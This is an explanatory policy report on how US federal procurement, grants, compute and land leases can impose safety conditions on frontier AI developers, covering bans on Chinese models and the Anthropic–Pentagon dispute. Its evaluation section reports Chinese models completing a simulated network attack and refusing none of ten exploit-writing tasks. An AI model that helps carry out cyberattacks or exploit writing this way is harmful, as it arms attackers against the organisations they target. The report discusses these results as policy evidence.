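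DHS issued the order under a 2018 supply-chain security law that isn't limited to China. The first company excluded under that law was Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm whose products US intelligence agencies had to remove in 2025 (Mayer Brown, *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, 2025).

The No Adversarial AI Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2025, would go further by barring agencies from buying or using AI from companies that a foreign adversary controls. A federal council would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*.

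The broadest proposal was the ban on foreign AI in GSA's March 2026 draft clause. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains that contractors could have used only "American AI Systems", generally those developed and produced in the United States, so the clause would have excluded French and Canadian models as well as Chinese ones.

When GSA dropped the ban in June, it added tests of foreign control. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a foreign government must not control the model or be able to compel disclosure of US government data, and an adversary government must not develop, manage or operate the model. It is unclear how these tests apply to a private Chinese company such as Moonshot. Moonshot is not part of the Chinese government, and if an American contractor runs Moonshot's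 model on its own servers, Beijing has no obvious way to demand the data. But a contracting officer could still decide that Chinese law gives the state enough power over Moonshot to count as control.

A developer can't escape any of these bans by making its models safer. DHS said it excluded DeepSeek because the company's servers are in China, Chinese authorities could access users' data, and the company's models and app may contain malware or security flaws. These are sensible concerns for an agency, but they have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Under the No Adversarial AI Act, a developer could get off the banned list by showing that no foreign adversary controls or influences it, but not by passing a test for dangerous abilities.

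### How close are the Chinese models?

The best Chinese model is now about three months behind the best American one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and was about six months behind.

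Government tests tend to show a larger gap. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In April, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) also reports new results from Artificial Analysis suggesting that Chinese open models are weaker than earlier estimates.

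The gap can be especially large on the hardest cyber tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government testers, had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

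However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. A developer with a testing duty would at least have to look for problems like these before release. Instead, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights after Z.ai had published them for anyone to download.

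### How widely do American companies use them?

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says Chinese models accounted for 89% of American companies' spending on open models.

That figure is a share of spending on open models, which made up only 4% of what these companies spent on models, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). Chinese open models therefore accounted for roughly 3.6% of the total. But spending understates use, because open models are much cheaper. Menlo put the average price at $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 4% of the spending buys about 18% of the tokens.

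Some prominent companies use Chinese models. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to them to cut costs. 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models in their services.

| Developer | Estimated lag behind the US frontier | Share of US firms' open-model spending | Named in the Pentagon or DHS ban? |
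|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026) | 61% | No |
| DeepSeek | 8 months (V4 Pro, April 2026) | 15% | Yes |
| Z.ai | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | 11% | No |
| Alibaba | No comparable estimate | 3% | No |

The lags come from different tests, so they give only a rough ranking. Even so, the two bans name a developer with 15% of this spending and leave out Moonshot, which has a stronger model and four times the share. The other five Chinese developers on the roster have almost no share in the survey figures. Alibaba matters more than its 3% share suggests, because developers have built more than 170,000 other models from its Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

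### What does a ban on contractors' use change?

If a defense contractor's programmers use a coding tool built on DeepSeek, section 1532 requires them to stop using it on software for the Pentagon, but they can still use it on software for a bank. If the tool were built on Moonshot's Kimi instead, as Cursor's is, they could use it for both unless the secretary issued guidance against Moonshot's models.

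The DHS order works similarly for civilian agencies. It does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (Yonhap, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Under the regulation behind such orders, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of rules, companies outside government must remove a banned product only where an order applies to federal contractors and subcontractors.

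The order's wording on third-party products clearly covers a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It is less clear whether the order covers a product whose makers used DeepSeek to write some of the code, or a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers. An agency may not know about such uses of DeepSeek, since it relies on the vendor to disclose them.

The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the ban could also influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose outside government work. This is plausible, since the federal accessibility rule spread to commercial software in the same way. But that rule set requirements for the software itself, whereas vendors can comply with the ban by switching to another model, which gives DeepSeek no reason to test or secure anything.

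A switch could improve safety indirectly if the new model's developer is more careful. A contractor that moved from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would get a model about three months behind, but from a company with federal business to protect. A switch from DeepSeek to Moonshot would not improve safety.

### Mistral and Cohere

France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are the best-known Western developers outside the United States, but neither is close enough to the frontier to be on the roster. Neither France nor Canada is a covered nation under Section 1532. The Trade Agreements Act generally lets French and Canadian products, but not Chinese ones, compete for larger federal contracts.

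Neither company received a 2025 Pentagon award or appeared on the Pentagon's May 2026 list for classified networks. An agency could still get their models through a cloud provider or another contractor, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. If either company sold directly to an agency, it could owe the same duties as an American contractor, including those in a safety clause.

GSA's June tests could cause problems for both companies. French or Canadian courts can order a local company to hand over data, which might count as a foreign government's power to compel disclosure. Each company could probably solve this by letting an American firm run its model on servers the developer can't access. The June draft also required contractors to disclose whether a model had been modified to comply with foreign rules, so Mistral would probably have to disclose any changes it made for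 the EU's AI Act.

Foreign developers' own governments have more leverage over them. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, and Canada said in December 2024 that it would give Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing power. Both governments presented these deals mainly as ways to keep control of important technology at home. Neither announcement included a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities, though the agreements themselves may.

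Canada's funding is the better opportunity to impose a safety condition. A developer needs computing power before it has a finished model, so the government could ask for a test plan before training starts. The sum was also large for a company of Cohere's size, so the company would find it hard to refuse. But a government paying to create a national champion may not want to slow it down.

Both companies made safety promises without a contract when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed too. The signatories agreed to publish how they would assess severe risks and what they would do if a model crossed a danger threshold. No one can sue them for breaking these promises, but the promises are more than US procurement has obtained from Z.ai.

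### Could other governments fill the gap?

Other governments also buy AI, and some could set conditions for companies that the US government excludes. So far, their purchasing terms address severe harm no more directly than the American ones do.

The **European Union** has template contract clauses that public bodies can choose to use when they buy AI. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to set up a risk management system before delivery. The clauses concern the system being bought, such as a tool for sorting benefit claims, more than the model underneath it. Europe's main safety duties for frontier models come from the AI Act, which applies whether or not a government is a customer.

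The AI Act does not require some tests for models just under its compute threshold, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. A European public body that bought access to such a model from its developer could still require those tests by contract.

British guidance is milder. In a 2024 procurement policy note, the United Kingdom suggested asking bidders whether they will use AI to deliver a service. The answer helps officials understand the bid, but the bidder doesn't have to change anything. Britain's AI Security Institute has been more useful for frontier safety than the country's purchasing rules, because it can test a model like Kimi K3 without buying it.

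The Chinese government is the only buyer with leverage over all nine Chinese developers. In October 2025 its internet regulator and economic planning agency issued guidance on large models in government, including an instruction to departments to keep state secrets out of models on unclassified systems. That protects the government's data, much as GSA's clause does. If Beijing wanted its suppliers to test for biological or cyber risks before publishing their weights, a purchasing condition would be an easy way to start and would cover developers that no American contract can reach. American procurement policy gives Beijing no particular reason to impose one.

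### Does binding American contractors help their rivals?

A serious objection to safety conditions is that they slow down the companies that accept them while Chinese developers carry on. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November, was 64 days behind the American frontier. If a contract condition had delayed the American release by 30 days and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, the gap would have been 34 days.

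Moonshot might not have kept to its schedule, though. In July, the Trump administration accused the company of using "covert" methods to build Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable. In September, three US security agencies said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models to train their own, a practice called distillation. Beijing rejects such accusations. If the accusations are true, delaying an American release also delays the companies copying it, so the lead shrinks by less than 30 days.

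The objection is also much weaker for some conditions than for others. A duty to guard model weights helps an American developer keep its lead, because stolen weights would give a rival the whole model at once. Most testing can happen while the developer is preparing the release anyway. A condition that made a model refuse more requests would put the developer at a greater disadvantage, since customers can switch to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which refuse less, and some of those customers would be the people the condition was meant to stop.

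American developers face little Chinese competition in the federal market because the bans and trade rules protect them. They compete with Chinese developers for private customers, and companies such as Coinbase say they are switching to Chinese models to save money. Closed models cost about five times as much per token as open ones, so the cost of a safety test is unlikely to decide many sales.

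The bans can influence foreign developers only if those companies can earn access to the American market by changing their behavior, and Washington has offered Chinese developers no such bargain. Defenders of the bans have a point that foreign firms want this access. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and an agreement like the Pentagon's 2025 awards, which had $200 million ceilings, could be worth more than that. But many Chinese developers earn little from American users, who can run the published weights themselves or pay an American company to do it.

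A more promising idea is to put the duty on whoever runs the model in the United States. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A host could test the model, add filters and monitor how customers use it. But the host couldn't make Moonshot test anything before release, and people could avoid the host by downloading the weights.

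## Can supply chains, grants or public compute reach developers without a federal contract?

Meta is the only American company on the roster without a contract to sell AI to federal agencies, so indirect routes can reach at most one more American developer. The supply chain is the most likely way to reach it. Grants and public compute currently reach no additional companies on the roster, mainly because the leading developers have far more money and computing power than the government has offered to share.

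The indirect routes may matter more for startups outside the roster. Some are raising billions of dollars to train large models, and one could reach the frontier before selling anything.

### Developers with no federal business

Meta makes almost all of its money from advertising, so it can pay for AI research without selling a model. Its models are still used in government work. In November 2024, it made Llama available to defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, which could download the weights under Meta's licence. As with other downloaded models, this placed no federal duties on Meta.

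Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is even further from federal purchasing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), SSI has raised about $8 billion and has roughly 50 employees, but has not released a model, a product or a paper. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects a July investment from Nvidia to multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. The companies didn't disclose the sum, which FutureSearch puts at $5 billion.

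In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one of SSI's investors expected its first model within days, but none appeared. FutureSearch now gives SSI an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and expects it to have a frontier-class model around April 2031, possibly without showing it to the public.

SSI has announced no federal contract, and state law might not reach it much better. It would become a frontier developer under California law as soon as it started a large enough training run, but with no revenue it would not have to publish a risk framework.

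Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July for businesses to customize, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company is already training more powerful successors to Inkling, which it concedes isn't the strongest model available. It raised $2 billion in 2025, before releasing anything, and has reportedly signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Google Cloud.

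Inkling's training compute is probably well below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The model has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). Thinking Machines would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Developers of recent open models have typically used tens of trillions.

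The Albanian government is the only one known to have invested in Thinking Machines. It put $10 million into the 2025 funding round, according to *Thinking Machines Lab*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. At the company's $12 billion valuation, that is a stake of less than 0.1%, too small to influence how the company tests its models.

### Following one duty down the supply chain

Tillipman argues that a developer can face federal requirements without signing a federal contract, because its customers have signed one. How well this works depends on every link between the agency and the developer.

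GSA's clause includes a seven-day notice requirement for weaker guardrails. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person contractor that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That tool could run on one of Meta's closed models, which the contractor would rent through a cloud provider.

GSA's clause applies to the first link, between the department and the software company, because the language model is a material feature of the tool and processes government documents. If the same model only powered the help button in a payroll program, the clause might not apply. The June draft exempted products in which the model was incidental, and Alston & Bird report that commenters found that term undefined or too narrow.

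Next, the software company has to pass the duty on to the cloud provider, which handles the department's documents. Small customers usually rent AI models under a standard click-through agreement, and a cloud provider is unlikely to rewrite it for a 200-person company. It may not have to, since the biggest cloud providers sell to agencies themselves and can offer the terms they already have for federal work. If this provider has no such terms, the company must find another provider or risk breaching its own contract.

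Whether the duty passes from the cloud provider to Meta, the last link in the chain, depends on who runs the model. GSA's final clause covers subcontractors that handle government data. If Meta runs the model on its own servers, it receives the department's documents and could be covered. If the cloud provider runs the model and keeps the documents away from Meta, the department has better privacy, but the duty probably applies only to the cloud provider and not to Meta, which trained the model.

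Suppose Meta updates the model so that it refuses fewer requests for help with hacking. Meta knows about the change immediately, but the cloud provider may know only that a new version has arrived. The software company must notify the government, but it may not notice the change because its customers use the tool to summarize medical claims. It can reliably give notice only if Meta has promised to warn the cloud provider and the cloud provider has promised to pass the warning on.

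Tillipman expects contractors to demand such promises because they could face suits under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes their own certifications false. She lists incident reporting and cooperation with audits among the terms that contractors may require in their agreements with suppliers. Whistleblowers add to the legal risk because any employee who knows of a false claim can sue on the government's behalf. They filed 1,297 such cases in fiscal year 2025, according to Baker Botts.

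But the risk falls on the contractor rather than the developer. Baker Botts points out that a whistleblower will sue whoever holds the contract, even if another firm controls the technology, and that a contractor may have no practical way to check what its supplier does. The contractor is also liable under the act only if it knew a claim was false or recklessly failed to find out. A sensible contractor would therefore get a written assurance from the developer and keep it on file, which would help in court even if the developer had changed nothing.

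GSA's March draft would have reached further. It defined a "service provider" as any entity that directly or indirectly supplied an AI system to the contractor, and made the contractor responsible for that entity's compliance. It also covered AI that contractors used internally, such as coding assistants. These provisions would have covered Meta no matter who ran the model. Unfortunately, the same draft contained the rule against refusals, so it would also have passed on a duty to weaken safeguards.

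Supply-chain conditions therefore add at most one firm on the roster, Meta. They could reach it if federal contractors rent its closed models and Meta handles the data, but there is no public evidence of such a contract. They are more useful for Anthropic, which sells to civilian agencies through resellers and may otherwise have few direct duties. They add none of the nine Chinese developers, because contractors can simply download those developers' weights.

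### Using the startups' own suppliers

Federal contract terms pass from a buyer to its suppliers, but SSI and Thinking Machines are customers. They buy chips or computing power from Nvidia and Google, both of which were on the Pentagon's May list for classified networks. A duty in Google's federal contract can bind Google's suppliers for that contract, but not the startups that rent its machines.

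An agency could try to reverse the usual flow-down by requiring Google, as a condition of federal business, to put safety terms in its agreement with any customer that trains a model above a set amount of compute. If all the large cloud companies accepted this condition, a startup would have trouble finding enough machines without accepting the safety terms. The terms would reach developers long before they had a product, which no ordinary flow-down does.

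Requiring cloud contractors to impose terms on the AI developers they supply would also be the most ambitious kind of firm-wide condition, because it would govern private deals outside the federal contract. Google's agreement with Thinking Machines has almost nothing to do with whether an agency gets a good price for Gemini, so a presidential order setting terms for such agreements would be vulnerable under the Procurement Act. Congress could regulate cloud companies directly, but then the duty would no longer depend on procurement. Meta would also be harder to reach than the startups because it builds many of its own data centers.

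### Would safety spread the way accessibility did?

The accessibility rule in Section 508 is the best evidence that federal purchasing can change products the government never buys. Congress added enforceable standards to it in 1998. Vendors then had to document how well their products met the standards, and Tillipman explains that this documentation became a credential outside the federal market. Other public bodies and large companies started asking for it, so a vendor without it could lose private sales.

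If the same happened with AI safety, Meta could be affected even without any link to a federal contract. A bank choosing a coding assistant might, like agency buyers, prefer a model that had gone through the government's frontier testing. The developer would have to test its base model only once and could show the result to every customer.

However, buyers had stronger reasons to ask for accessibility. A university that buys accessible software gets a product its blind students can use, and disability law may require it to provide one anyway. It gains almost nothing from knowing that a model can't help someone make a pathogen, because the victims would probably be other people. Customers care more about security because they don't want their data stolen. A developer that secures its servers for that reason may protect its model weights as well, so a duty to protect weights has a better chance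 of spreading.

The accessibility standards are also public, and anyone with a screen reader can check a vendor's claims. By contrast, the threshold for a "covered frontier model" is classified. Tillipman describes the designation as a risk label and warns against reading it as a seal of approval. A private buyer can't tell from the label whether the developer fixed the problems that testers found.

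Even accessibility requirements have spread unevenly. In a 2023 assessment, GSA found that less than 30% of the government's most-viewed websites, documents and other technology fully met accessibility standards that had taken effect more than two decades earlier. Private customers have less reason to insist on a requirement if agencies don't insist on it themselves.

The comparison fails for SSI, which has no customers who could ask for a credential. Thinking Machines wants business customers, so it might respond to such requests, but the White House's August framework covers only closed models and its model, Inkling, is open. A market standard could give Meta a real incentive, but Meta still would not count as a developer bound by procurement conditions, because nobody could enforce the standard against it.

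### Grants

Grants look promising because they can pay for a model that doesn't exist yet, so the government could set terms before training starts. In August 2025, for example, the National Science Foundation promised $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab in Seattle, and Nvidia added $77 million. The institute is to build open models for scientists and publish the training data and code along with the weights.

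The main condition of that award is openness, which helps other researchers study how models work but would be unsuitable for a model with dangerous abilities. The award could also include a safety term, such as a test for biological risks before each release. The institute's models are far from the frontier, so for now such a test would be cheap and would probably find little.

The bigger problem is that grants are small compared with what developers raise from investors. The foundation's $75 million is less than 4% of what Thinking Machines raised in one round and less than 1% of what SSI has raised. None of the five American companies on the roster is known to depend on a federal grant.

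The government does sometimes spend more. *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Award for Semiconductor R&D* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to develop materials. The money supports work on chemicals, magnets, catalysts and batteries for semiconductor supply chains. SandboxAQ doesn't compete with OpenAI or Google, so the award doesn't add to the number of frontier developers reached. But $500 million is a quarter of what Thinking Machines raised in its 2025 funding round, and a startup would think hard before refusing that much over a testing requirement.

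Such a condition would also be on fairly firm legal ground, like a test of a model the government buys. But an agency would first have to decide to fund a frontier developer. Private investors have offered these companies billions of dollars without asking for government tests, so a grant would have to be large or include something else the companies want. For now, grants don't extend the government's reach to any more firms on the roster.

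### Public computing power

The government could instead offer computing power. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. Startups can apply if they have a federal grant. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, which is about a third of what SSI has raised in a little over two years.

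OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta joined the pilot as contributors, so a safety condition on users would not bind them. It would apply mostly to professors and students.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is more ambitious. President Trump created it in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one platform. The White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the platform to be able to support large-scale model training. It also requires the energy secretary to set strict cybersecurity and data access rules for outside partners, and to establish procedures for vetting all users.

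Those rules protect the government's data and machines from careless or hostile partners. The order does not require partners to test their own models for dangerous abilities. The Institute for Law & AI still sees the mission as an opportunity to modernize oversight of research that could be used for harm as well as good, because the mission combines AI, large datasets and automated laboratories.

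The government's bargaining position is weak because companies are giving it computing power. In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, Host (2026) interviewed an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, who described companies investing in the mission now in the hope of revenue later. In July 2026, for example, Google promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits for researchers. An official who wants more gifts like this may hesitate to ask the donors for a safety audit.

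Even the largest public machines are small compared with private ones. The table gives computing power in Nvidia H100 equivalents, the same unit as the earlier estimates for the roster. The figures for individual sites are rough conversions from chip counts, based on counting one of El Capitan's AMD chips as about one H100 and one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as 2.5 H100s.

| Computing resource | Owner or main user | Status | H100 equivalents |
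|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, California | Energy Department | Operating since 2024 | About 44,000 |
| Solstice, Illinois | Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | Announced in October 2025 | About 250,000 |
| Abilene campus, Texas | OpenAI | Planned size | About 1 million |
| All sites | SpaceXAI | Estimate for December 2025 | 615,000 |
| All sites | OpenAI | Estimate for December 2025 | 1.74 million |

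El Capitan mainly serves nuclear weapons research, so a company couldn't train a commercial model on it. Solstice would be much more useful, with about a quarter of the capacity planned at Abilene. Access to Solstice might attract a startup, but probably not for long. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 290 megawatts of computing capacity in 2028, while El Capitan draws about 30.

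The federal data give the government more leverage. The White House describes them as the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, and a developer can't get the restricted parts by buying more chips. In exchange for letting a company train on sensitive biological data, the Energy Department could require it to test the resulting model before release. Like other conditions on a single model, this would be fairly safe from legal challenge but wouldn't cover the company's other models.

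The Genesis Mission currently adds no developers to the count. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. All four already had federal agreements of other kinds, and Meta was not on the list.

### Data centers on federal land

Land is the most promising thing the government can offer a frontier developer. Even a well-funded company may wait years for permits and electricity, and the government controls some large sites with good power connections.

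President Biden tried to use this in January 2025. His order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the defense and energy secretaries to each look for at least three sites they could lease out for "frontier AI data centers", meaning those capable of producing a model that roughly matched the state of the art. The order therefore targeted the data centers where developers train their most powerful models.

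The order also treated security and safety as reasons for federal involvement. It made it federal policy to protect laboratories that develop, store or use powerful AI with cyber, supply-chain and physical safeguards, and it called for more work on evaluating and managing the risks of future models. Its definition of "lab-security measures" included preventing unauthorized access to anything stored in a data center, which would cover the theft of model weights. The developers would have been tenants with a contract, so the two departments could have written these measures into the leases.

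The plan might also have reached startups. In its *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), the White House promised some of the new capacity to small businesses and startups. A company like Thinking Machines could then have trained its models at a site with federal security rules without selling anything to the government.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, according to a note to the US Code republished by CounselStack. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by criticizing the order's diversity and climate requirements. The revocation also removed the order's security provisions, even though the administration has since shown considerable interest in protecting American models from theft.

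Trump's replacement order offers developers more support than Biden's did and imposes fewer requirements, with no counterpart to Biden's policy on laboratory security. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* lists the forms of support as loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces). Data centers can qualify if they need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

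The government is still looking for tenants. In April 2025, the Energy Department asked industry how to develop AI data centers on its land. The law firm Pillsbury describes the department's July announcement as part of a coordinated push with the new order. The department chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It could include a security duty in any lease it signs there, and would have good reason to, because some of these sites also handle nuclear material.

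Conditions on federal land leases could in principle reach Meta, the last American firm on the roster, because it builds enough data centers to be a plausible tenant. SSI or Thinking Machines could also become tenants if they needed more power than they could find elsewhere. But no roster firm is known to have accepted a safety obligation in exchange for federal land, and a company that disliked the terms could build on private land, though more slowly.

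A lease would also apply mainly to the site. Meta could train a model in Idaho under strict security and then copy the weights to a less secure building in another state, unless the lease also covered copies kept elsewhere. And if the department leased the land to a data center company that rented its machines to Meta, the rental contract would have to impose the security requirements on Meta.

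## What happened when Anthropic refused the government's terms?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The government responded by telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and designating the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, although the Pentagon could have just bought from another company. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, so the Pentagon's own ban on Claude still stands.

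### From agreement to ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not contest. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic signed the prototype agreement described earlier.

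Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. (Claude's training is a separate matter, since it can make the model refuse a request that the contract allows.)

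In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

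Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo of January 2026 made the Pentagon's position department policy. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

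Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

### The ban, the boycott and the designations

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though heavier users such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as writing advertisements.

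Several agencies acted the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, including its work as a subcontractor. The following week, the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal issued stop-work orders.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and its amended agreement for classified networks is dated the same day, February 27. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If the limits OpenAI says it kept are binding, the Pentagon accepted roughly what it was punishing Anthropic for insisting on. The Intercept's reading suggests they aren't binding, which would mean OpenAI agreed to what Anthropic had refused.

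The formal designations came in two letters that Anthropic received on March 4. The law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that each letter relied on a different statute:

- Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons, because of the risk that an adversary might sabotage them.
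- Section 4713 of the title on public contracts is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the same law that DHS later used against DeepSeek.

On March 9, Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal trial court in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### The California ruling

On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. On August 27, she ruled that all three were unlawful retaliation against Anthropic for its speech.

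A company claiming retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and Lin found a good deal of evidence that Anthropic's was. The Pentagon had not treated Anthropic's two limits as a security risk in the two years they had been in place, and nobody there had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the news. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

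The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, which would have been a valid defense if true. Lin was not convinced, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic on March 4, a day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That was hard to reconcile with treating the company as a suspected saboteur.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. According to its appeal brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic 2026), the company received one formal determination on March 19, ten days after it sued. An earlier hearing might have cleared up a basic mistake. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut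 down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then stopped relying on that danger and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it.

Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, which has little in common with a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained why a milder measure would not be enough. Its own rules require the intelligence undersecretary to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's boycott.

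Anthropic lost a few of its claims, including one that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to pick another AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The case in Washington (No. 26-1049, later combined with No. 26-1162) concerned only the section 4713 designation. On April 8, the court refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*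 (2026)).

On September 25, the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the 2018 law.

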